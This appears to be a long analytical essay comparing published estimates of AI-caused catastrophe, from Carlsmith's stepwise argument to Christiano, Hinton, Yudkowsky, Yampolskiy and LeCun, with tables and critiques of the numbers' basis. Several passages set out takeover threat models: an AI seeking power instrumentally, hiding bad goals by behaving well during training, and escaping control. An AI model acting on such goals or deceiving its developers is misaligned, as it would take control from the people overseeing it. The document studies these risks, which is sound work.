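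In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. They put AGI by 2070 at 40%, which gives

0.4 × 6% = 2.4%

from that route alone. This is higher than their 1%, but it covers another 130 years and isn't limited to power-seeking.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little after reading the reviews. Few of the written arguments persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. But he reasoned that since higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, their low numbers should make him at least a little less worried.

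### Ord's one in ten

Ord's estimate, in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, takes fewer steps. Ord started from the view among AI experts that there is roughly an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the next hundred years. If that happens, he wrote, nobody should be shocked if these systems rather than humans end up controlling the future, given how hard it looks to align them with human values. In an interview that year, he put the chance of coming through the transition with humanity still in charge at about 80%. The two numbers give

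0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

Ord's estimate is better treated as an overall judgement than as a short version of Carlsmith's calculation. The 20% doesn't follow from a model, and Ord presented all the estimates in the book as rough best guesses that could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. A flaw in one argument about power-seeking would therefore lower Ord's number less than Carlsmith's.

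### Whether multiplying steps gives too low an answer

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. He argues that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%. Whatever the argument is about, multiplying *n* such steps then gives about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares suspects that the multi-step format produced it.

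This can happen when the steps share a cause and people don't take that into account. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will handle AI incompetently. If it does, each of six steps towards catastrophe is 95% likely, and if it doesn't, each is 25% likely. Taken separately, every step has a probability of 60%, and multiplying gives

0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 4.7%.

The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.95<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.25<sup>6</sup> ≈ 37%.

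Each step that comes true is evidence that the world is incompetent, which makes the next step more likely. Someone who allowed for this would give the steps probabilities of roughly 60%, 80%, 90%, 94%, 95% and 95%. Few people are comfortable writing numbers as high as the last four, and Soares thinks that even his own were too low.

But moderate answers can also make the total too high. Suppose Thorstad's six probabilities are correct, but he had felt that no careful person should go below 10% on any step. He would have changed alignment difficulty from 0.1% to 10% and disempowerment from 0.5% to 10%, giving

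0.75 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04%.

That is 2,000 times his actual estimate. If Soares had refused to go above 90% on any step, his six-step total would have fallen from 69% to 50%. Avoiding extreme probabilities lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. Whether it made Carlsmith's answer too low or too high depends on whether the true probabilities are mostly high or include some tiny ones, which the reviewers disagree about.

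The published answers give some support to Soares. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate is 1%. Some of the difference could come from catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and a product of medians doesn't have to equal the median of the forecasters' overall estimates. Most of the other reviewers gave overall estimates that match their products, so we can't tell whether their direct estimates would have been different.

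Carlsmith knew about the problem and included a three-premise version:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 5%.

This doesn't settle much, because he was already used to the six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent. He also restated the argument in terms of survival, but Soares replied that humanity still survives in this version if any one premise fails. Soares suggested an argument in which survival requires all of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

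Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. In his view, the right number of steps depends on the claim. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and, just afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them requires several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to assess it. He thinks the argument about AI has at least two separate parts and probably three, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a serious problem, and people have to fail to solve it. That seems right, so merging the parts into one guess could hide real reasons for doubt.

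Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can't explain most of the range, even if it pushes estimates down. The superforecasters' overall median was about five times the product of their step estimates. Raising every estimate fivefold would take Carlsmith's original 5% to about 25%, and Thorstad's to only 0.0001%.

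## Numbers given by named individuals, from near zero to above 99 percent

Most probabilities in the news are each one person's estimate, given in an interview or a social media post without the steps that Carlsmith wrote out.

### Between 10% and 50%

| Who | When | Number | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI |
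| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award-winning computer scientist | July 2023 | About 20% | "Catastrophic" | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Perhaps ten years |
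| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year |

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, posted the 10% figure after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger attached no condition to the 10% in the sentence that Harford quotes. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, presents it as the risk without proper safeguards, and adds that Hubinger called current risks low. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributed the number to Coxon. Whether the estimate assumes a lack of safeguards matters more than who gave it. Christiano's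 2023 probability of a takeover by human-built AI systems, for example, was more than three times as high if nobody tried to prevent it.

In a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, Nanda gave a probability of "at least 10%" and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He had put existential catastrophe by 2070 at 9% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. His estimate doesn't seem to have changed much after several years of rapid AI progress, although the newer figure is only a lower bound.

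Hinton first put the risk at about 10% in 2023, after leaving Google. In June 2024 he said his own impression was that the risk is above 50%, but he lowered it to between 10% and 20% because other people he respects are less worried. The lower range is therefore a kind of average of his view and theirs.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed reasonable and that 1% would be silly. According to 凤凰网, he also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. His probability has barely changed, although the date he expects has moved decades closer. He may think the same total risk will arrive sooner, or his estimate may be too rough to reflect the change. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton said on CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

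Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. In 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replies that he isn't predicting anything and only wants people to understand that the danger is real. He says nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. This is a fair defence of giving a number, but if the number isn't a prediction, the gap between Hinton's 10% and someone else's 20% doesn't measure how much they disagree. Hinton sees a danger because he thinks an AI system mainly tries to achieve the goal people give it, and along the way may "derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

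Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is for an outcome so loosely defined that it could include a terrible war or a permanent dictatorship. He may think extinction much less likely. Bengio explained his 20% with two inputs: a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Those inputs give

0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 25%.

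Bengio's stated figure is a little lower, which would make sense if he thinks that some of these attacks would fail.

### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Christiano's 2023 figures for takeover and for mass death are almost equal, but they only partly overlap. The breakdown in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides the 22% for takeover into 15 points for AI systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build in turn. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war during the upheaval that AI brings. The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is therefore

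22% + 20% − 11% = 31%.

He asked readers to treat all the figures as having half a significant digit.

By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November, just after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

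A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a number for the next year alone: "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Without precautions that slow developers down, he said, the risk would be significantly higher. The answers fit together. A 50% risk over three years, spread evenly, is 21% a year, because

1 − 0.5<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.21.

His figure for a single year is now nearly half the 22% he gave in 2023 for all time. The coin flip is a worse comparison because it assumes full speed, while the 22% allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he spoke as a private citizen and that his reasons for alarm included the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month.

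At least part of the increase comes from his expecting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) much sooner. He gives it about a one in three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace. If only a superintelligence could take over, a risk above 10% in that year implies a chance of takeover above 30% once one exists.

### Above 90%: Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

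1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will try to do.
2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. It keeps looking for ways round whatever blocks it.
3. What it ends up wanting need not match what the training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.
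4. For nearly all the goals that could result, keeping humans alive would not be the best way to achieve them. People use energy and materials that the AI could use, and they might build a rival.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, perhaps by means that nobody had thought of. Developers can test their safety methods on weaker systems, but the first test that matters is on a system that can kill everyone if the methods fail.

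In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he found Yudkowsky's book better than he had expected but remains too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk. He once raised a common objection with Yudkowsky in person, that an AI can't want to kill people unless it has wants. The book's answer is that a chess program defends its queen whether or not it feels anything. Gowers now describes his objection as a beginner's argument with well-known replies.

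The book gives no probability, and its title is a conditional. Someone could accept every step and still put extinction at 50% if they thought there was an even chance of governments stopping anyone from building superintelligence. Lists of p(doom) estimates usually put Yudkowsky above 95%, without a date or a condition. Soares's written figure, in his review of Carlsmith's report, was above 77% by 2070. He put the chance that the necessary AI would be possible by then at 85%, so his estimate if it is possible was at least

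0.77 / 0.85 ≈ 91%.

An estimate above 90% depends mostly on the fourth step. If a fair share of the goals that training might produce left humans alive, even an unstoppable AI might not kill everyone, and an estimate that high would be hard to defend.

### Whether ignorance about an AI's goals favours doom

Yudkowsky thinks that the less anyone knows about a superintelligence's goals, the more confident they should be that it would kill people. He disagrees with those who, as often happens, have no idea what it would want and conclude that the outcome is a toss-up. A person who knows nothing about next week's lottery draw should be almost certain that their ticket will lose, because nearly every possible draw makes it lose. Similarly, humans need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and nearly every way of rearranging the planet for some other purpose would remove at least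 one of these.

If one in a thousand possible goals leaves room for humans, and the AI's goal is chosen at random, the chance of a bad outcome is 99.9%.

The main answer is that training is nothing like a lottery machine, which people build to make every draw equally likely. Developers choose the training material, reward some behaviour and discard systems that behave badly. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all this effort has no useful effect on the AI's goals, so that they are as good as random, and a 60% chance that it produces goals with room for humans. The probability of a bad outcome is then

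0.4 × 99.9% + 0.6 × 0% ≈ 40%.

Anyone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe above 95% must be at least 95% sure that the effort to prevent it will fail. Ignorance can't justify such a confident claim about training.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), describe a case where the same reasoning fails. A large neural network could fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of them would give useless answers to new examples. Counting these ways would therefore lead us to expect such networks to fail on new examples, but they often do well.

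The count also depends on how one divides up the possible goals. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in 2023 that any goal of the form "make X true" has many more detailed versions, such as "make X true by means of these actions". An AI with one of these detailed goals might have no reason to seek power beyond what the listed actions require. Achiam concluded that nobody knows whether most goals lead to power-seeking. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* accepts the logic but finds it absurd that power-seeking goals might be vanishingly rare, since people spend most of their lives on subgoals they would not otherwise care about.

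A stronger reply from Yudkowsky's side, which Carlsmith also made to Garfinkel, is that an AI with bad goals might behave well throughout training. Correct answers to new test questions show that a network has learned the task, but not what it would do if it had the power to ignore its developers. This is a good reason not to assume that training will work, but it falls well short of showing that training will almost certainly fail, or that the resulting AI won't care even slightly about people. Christiano, who thinks such slight concern is the main reason humans might survive a takeover, wrote in 2023 that he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction.

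### Above 99%: Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy's figures run from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and Scribner quotes 99.99%. Yampolskiy's argument depends more on whether anyone could control an AI than on what it would want.

He first argues that people can't predict what a more intelligent system will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof by contradiction. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

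*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that no form of control is both safe and complete, because the better a system protects people from their own bad orders, the less control they have. For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. One that interprets the order more sensibly pulls over where it is safe, and a still more helpful one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and finds a rest stop. A car that acts on its own view of the passenger's interests might drive to the gym without waiting for an order.

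The last step in Yampolskiy's argument is that the safeguards would have to work forever, because a superintelligence would keep acting and changing itself indefinitely and a single failure could be fatal. He compares this to building a perpetual motion machine. His number is thus conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it has no real deadline.

The premise that safety must never fail does most to push the number so close to 100%. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of disaster within a century and 99.996% within a thousand years:

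1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.99996.

The best reply is that the annual risk may not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, perhaps because reliable AI systems help guard against unreliable ones, the total risk never exceeds about 18%. To justify 99.99%, Yampolskiy needs to explain why the risk won't fall like this.

The proof about prediction also proves less than he needs. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, but anyone can predict that they will beat a beginner. A developer might know that an AI won't harm people without knowing what it will do next. And people can lose control of an AI without going extinct if it goes on treating them well, though few of them might like living that way.

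### Below 0.01%

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known person at the low end. Lists of estimates put him below 0.01%, based on an April 2024 press report that he thought AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The comparison fits the figure, since participants in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 from all natural causes, including asteroids, at about 0.004%. But LeCun may not hold that figure firmly. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* asked whether he had ever said that the risk was even below 0.1%, and thought his position was closer to "this looks manageable". In Scribner, LeCun says that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which could be true even if the probability were far above 0.01%.

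His reasons are clearer than his number. He thinks language models are less intelligent than Hinton believes and won't lead directly to human-level AI. He also rules out a sudden jump to superintelligence, so he thinks people would have time to correct mistakes.

LeCun's main argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says evolution gave that desire to social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, don't have it. He adds that the most intelligent humans are mostly not the ones who want to lead. AI systems could therefore be smarter than people and still work for them, as a politician's staff may be smarter than the politician.

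Finally, he expects engineers to give AI systems fixed objectives and built-in guardrails. dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he compared the problem to aeroplane safety and called major harm extremely unlikely if people engineer AI properly.

An estimate as low as LeCun's depends mostly on the claim that AI won't seek power unless someone builds in the desire for it. In Perrigo, *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, the interviewer objects that the people who want to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answers that evolution gave humans that urge. His answer explains where human ambition comes from but doesn't address the possibility that one ambitious AI system among many might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

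A better reply is instrumental convergence: an AI could seek power as a means to some other goal, without any urge to dominate. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest to grow palm oil, and hardly any of them wanted to rule over orangutans. LeCun could still be right that guardrails would prevent this, but then his estimate depends on everyone using them. If there were a 5% chance that somebody built superintelligence without adequate guardrails, and a 1% chance that this killed everyone, the total would be

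0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%,

five times the limit that the lists attribute to him.

The software engineer Grady Booch gave an even lower probability in December 2023, comparing it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into a corner and suffocate him. The chance of finding every oxygen molecule in the same half of an ordinary room has more than 10<sup>25</sup> zeros after the decimal point, a probability too low for any argument about AI to support.

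Achiam gave the clearest low number in 2022, when he put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million. He said only that the chance within a hundred years was much less than 100%. He has also called unconcerned optimism "indefensible", and he thinks people might use a perfectly obedient AI to invent a weapon that kills everyone.

According to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Achiam believes that physical limits largely rule out a very fast rise to superintelligence. He doubts that misaligned goals usually lead to power-seeking, for the reason given above about detailed goals. He thinks AI developers could achieve a lot with ordinary safety engineering: listing the hazards, ranking them and dealing with each. He prefers to ask how likely particular scenarios are, and considers it very implausible that AI will deliberately kill everyone soon.

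The short deadline makes the speed of AI progress the most important premise. If nobody builds a superintelligence by 2032, most of the ways that AI could kill everyone by then disappear. The best reply is that nobody could be sure enough that superintelligence won't arrive by then to justify an estimate of one in a million, because the chance that Achiam's picture of AI progress was wrong must have been far higher. According to the analysis, judging scenarios one by one also treats every unforeseen disaster as a good outcome.

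In 2022, Achiam's estimate of one in a million was not unusual for such an early date. The median superforecaster gave the same probability for extinction by 2030. In 2026, Hubinger's estimate for almost the same outcome over the following decade was at least 100,000 times as high.

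## Where the estimates cluster on a common scale

Individual estimates range from 0% to above 99%, but group medians span much less. The table sorts the main figures into three blocks by outcome and orders each block by probability. "Argument" marks an argument-based estimate and "judgement" an overall judgement.

| Outcome | Who | Deadline | People | Kind | Probability | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
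| Extinction | College graduates, answering "1 in X" | 2100 | Up to 912 | Judgement | 1 in 30 million | −7.5 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2030 | 88 | Judgement | 0.0001% | −6.0 |
| Extinction | Achiam, 2022 | Ten years | 1 | Judgement | 0.0001% | −6.0 |
| Extinction | LeCun | None | 1 | Judgement | Below 0.01% | Below −4.0 |
| Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 2030 | 29 | Judgement | 0.02% | −3.7 |
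| Extinction | Best-scoring superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 16 | Judgement | 0.088% | −3.1 |
| Extinction or million-year collapse | Sceptics, 2023 | 2100 | 11 | Judgement | 0.12% | −2.9 |
| Extinction | Best-scoring AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 5 | Judgement | 0.24% | −2.6 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 88 | Judgement | 0.38% | −2.4 |
| Extinction | College graduates, answering in percentages | 2100 | 912 | Judgement | 2% | −1.7 |
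| Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 29 | Judgement | 3% | −1.5 |
| Extinction | Hubinger, 2026 | Ten years | 1 | Judgement | Over 10% | Above −1.0 |
| Extinction or million-year collapse | Worried experts, 2023 | 2100 | 11 | Judgement | 20% | −0.6 |
| Extinction | Yudkowsky | None | 1 | Argument | Over 95% | Above +1.3 |
| Extinction | Yampolskiy | None | 1 | Argument | 99.9% or more | +3.0 or more |
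| 10% threshold | AI models, 2026 | 12 months | 4 models | Judgement | 0.01% | −4.0 |
| 10% threshold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2030 | 88 | Judgement | 0.01% | −4.0 |
| 10% threshold | Expert panel, 2026 | 2030 | 339 (whole panel) | Judgement | 0.3% | −2.5 |
| 10% threshold | AI experts, 2022 | 2030 | 30 | Judgement | 0.35% | −2.5 |
| 10% threshold | AI models, 2026 | 2030 | 4 models | Judgement | 0.47% | −2.3 |
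| 10% threshold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 88 | Judgement | 2.13% | −1.7 |
| 10% threshold | Expert panel, 2026 | 2100 | 339 (whole panel) | Judgement | 5% | −1.3 |
| 10% threshold | AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 30 | Judgement | 12% | −0.9 |
| 10% threshold | AI models, 2026 | 2100 | 4 models | Judgement | 12.3% | −0.9 |
| 10% threshold | Metaculus, two medians multiplied | 2100 | Unknown | Judgement | 13% | −0.8 |
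| Existential catastrophe | Thorstad | 2070 | 1 | Argument | 0.00002% | −6.7 |
| Existential catastrophe | Superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith, 2023 | 2070 | 21 | Judgement | 1% | −2.0 |
| Extinction or disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | 100 years | 655 | Judgement | 5% | −1.3 |
| Extinction or disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 1,321 | Judgement | 5% | −1.3 |
| Existential catastrophe | Carlsmith, 2021 | 2070 | 1 | Argument | 5%, later over 10% | −1.3, later above −1.0 |
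| Existential catastrophe | AI safety and governance researchers, 2021 | None | 75 | Judgement | 10% | −1.0 |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | 2120 | 1 | Judgement | 10% | −1.0 |
| Takeover | Christiano, 2026 | One year | 1 | Judgement | About 10% | −1.0 |
| Takeover | Christiano, 2023 | None | 1 | Judgement | 22% | −0.5 |
| Takeover | Samotsvety, 2022 | 2100 | 11 | Judgement | 25% | −0.5 |
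| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | AI safety leaders, 2026 | 2100 | 59 | Judgement | 25% | −0.5 |
| Drastic loss of the future's value | Bensinger's survey, 2021 | None | 44 | Judgement | 30% | −0.4 |
| Existential catastrophe | Soares | 2070 | 1 | Argument | Over 77% | Above +0.5 |

Most group estimates for 2100 lie between about 0.4% and 25%, but that range combines three outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave extinction a 0.38% chance and AI experts gave it 3%. Estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity range from 2% to 13%. The 25% estimate is for takeover or disempowerment.

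Several groups also fall outside the range. The best-scoring participants in the tournament gave 0.088% and 0.24% for extinction, and the 2023 sceptics gave 0.12%. The worried experts in the same study gave 32% for the death of more than 60% of people by 2100. But the organisers had picked both 2023 groups for their opinions.

Both estimates above 90% come from individuals and have no date. Most of those below 0.01% come from individuals or have a deadline within about ten years, the exception being the college graduates' median in the "1 in X" format. Some individuals give estimates below 0.01% even for distant deadlines. Thorstad gave one for 2070, and Hadshar lists James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120. Estimates with short deadlines are not always low. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's AI models produced an estimate of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within 12 months,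 and two months later Christiano estimated the chance of a takeover within a year at about 10%.

### The same outcome by the same date

For extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median is 8 times the superforecasters', a gap of 0.9 in log-odds. For the 10% threshold by 2100, the highest figure is 6 times the lowest, a gap of 0.8. When answers to different questions are mixed, they range from 0.38% to 25%, a ratio of 66 and a gap of 1.9. Comparing only answers to the same question therefore removes more than half of the apparent disagreement. Some of that reduction is artificial, because Samotsvety and the AI safety leaders did not answer the matched questions.

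Estimates vary more within a group than between the two groups' medians. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. That range spans 1.7 in log-odds, nearly twice the gap between the two medians. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. Knowing that someone is an AI expert therefore tells us fairly little about their estimate.

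### Which estimates count as extreme

The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is a convenient reference point, although it is for extinction or disempowerment and the other estimates here cover various outcomes.

| Estimate | Distance from 5% in percentage points | Distance from 5% in log-odds | Distance from 50% in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
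| 25% (AI safety leaders) | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 95% (Yudkowsky's lower limit) | 90 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

On a percentage scale, the superforecasters seem to nearly agree with the AI researchers, while the safety leaders are 20 points away. In log-odds, though, the superforecasters are further from the researchers than the safety leaders are. Similarly, LeCun is only 5 points from the researchers and Yudkowsky is at least 90, but LeCun is slightly further away in log-odds. On that scale, 0.38% is as far from 50% as 99.62% is, and almost twice as far as 95% is.

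Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence a person would need to change their mind. Someone at 5% would need evidence favouring doom by a factor of 361 to reach 95%, and evidence against it by a factor of 526 to reach 0.01%. Percentages are better for measuring how much a change in the estimate changes the expected number of deaths. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, moving from 5% to 0.38% lowers that number by about 370 million, while moving from 5% to 95% raises it by 7.2 billion. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates are about equally far from 5% in log-odds, but adopting Yudkowsky's would change the expected deaths far more.

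### How selection shapes the picture

The medians in the third block are higher for groups whose work is more closely tied to AI risk, rising from 1% for superforecasters to 5% for AI researchers and 10% to 30% for safety specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection inflates even the lower figures. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful has reason to think it could do great harm. Forecasting also attracts people from effective altruism.

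Narayanan and Kapoor add that a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who answers 0% if the event then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer answering near the top of their range. This matters little for the tournament's forecasts for 2100, which the organisers rewarded differently. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. That may be fair in a policy debate, but it means their list can't establish whether the estimates are too high overall.

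Journalists choose from a much smaller set of people. Scribner covered Yampolskiy, LeCun, Musk, Amodei and Hinton, whose estimates include both ends of the range. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) has a table of five people: Sam Altman (above 0%), Amodei (10–25%), Musk (10–30%), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (above 80%) and Yudkowsky (above 95%). Nobody in the table gave a specific number below 10%, though half of AI researchers gave 5% or less.

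One popular online list has estimates from 39 named people, taken from podcasts, social media posts and news stories. Ten of the 39 (26%) give 70% or more, compared with 15% of those at the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders. The list's median is about 18%, using the midpoint of each range. At least four of the numbers come from a single podcast, *Doom Debates*. People who think the subject is silly are presumably less likely to go on such a podcast or to have a number to collect.

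The list also makes different statements look alike. Christiano appears at 50%, his rough figure for humanity irreversibly damaging its future, rather than at 22%, his figure for takeover. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, appears at 10–90%, though he wrote only that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go outside that range. The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is dated 2025 but comes from a 2011 interview.

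Michael Aird's database of published estimates of existential risk seems to have had the opposite bias. In 2021 Aird compared Bensinger's survey with about 15 AI estimates in the database, and the survey ranked roughly fourth highest. This puzzled Aird, because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suggested that, with so few public numbers, the first people to publish might have been optimists by chance and made other optimists more willing to publish.

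Estimates can become more alarming as people repeat them. Amodei spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Hubinger's 10% was for the decade after September 2026, but at one point Shendruk gives the deadline as 2030.

### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that nobody can justify any of these numbers to a sceptic. An insurer estimating the risk of a car crash can point to thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, and physics and nuclear test data indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. But there are no past cases of people losing control of a superintelligence, and no theory for estimating how likely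 that is. A forecaster can offer only personal judgement and a good record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can have a good record while badly overestimating small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives less than 1%. Showing that this forecaster is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

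Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only 1% of the questions are about events with a probability below 1%. A test made up of very unlikely events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only

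0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%.

Researchers could therefore test whether a forecaster inflates small probabilities. They would still not know whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so the lack of similar cases remains a serious problem.

Averaging experts' guesses removes errors that point in different directions, and the tournament's median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's on questions that have been settled. Shendruk's further claim that combining guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one is therefore too strong, although averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

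Data on smaller harms from AI, which Harford hopes will be informative, may not provide a basis for estimates either. According to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

Harford's own complaint is mostly that predictions often aren't useful. People often make them as small talk or to get attention, and even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. A large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power without seriously considering what kinds of machine would supply it. The company could have forecast demand exactly and still failed to foresee laptops and games consoles. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom)s is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

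The usual reply to all of these objections is that decisions imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure would halve the probability *p* of an AI catastrophe, and would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe. If *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, the measure is worth its cost on average when

0.5 × *p* × *L* > 0.001 × *L*, or *p* > 0.2%.

A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. Its decision depends only on whether the risk is above that threshold, so estimates of 2% and 13% lead to the same choice.

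Narayanan and Kapoor also make probability judgments. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable.

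Their better argument is about legitimacy. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject, though they don't object to forecasting as research. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, but it can't settle whether to restrict AI development, because the case for restriction depends on how large the risk is. And if the risk is large, leaving AI unrestricted also imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

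Hadshar reports that the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed about how large the risk was.

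## Which estimates the correction for model uncertainty moves

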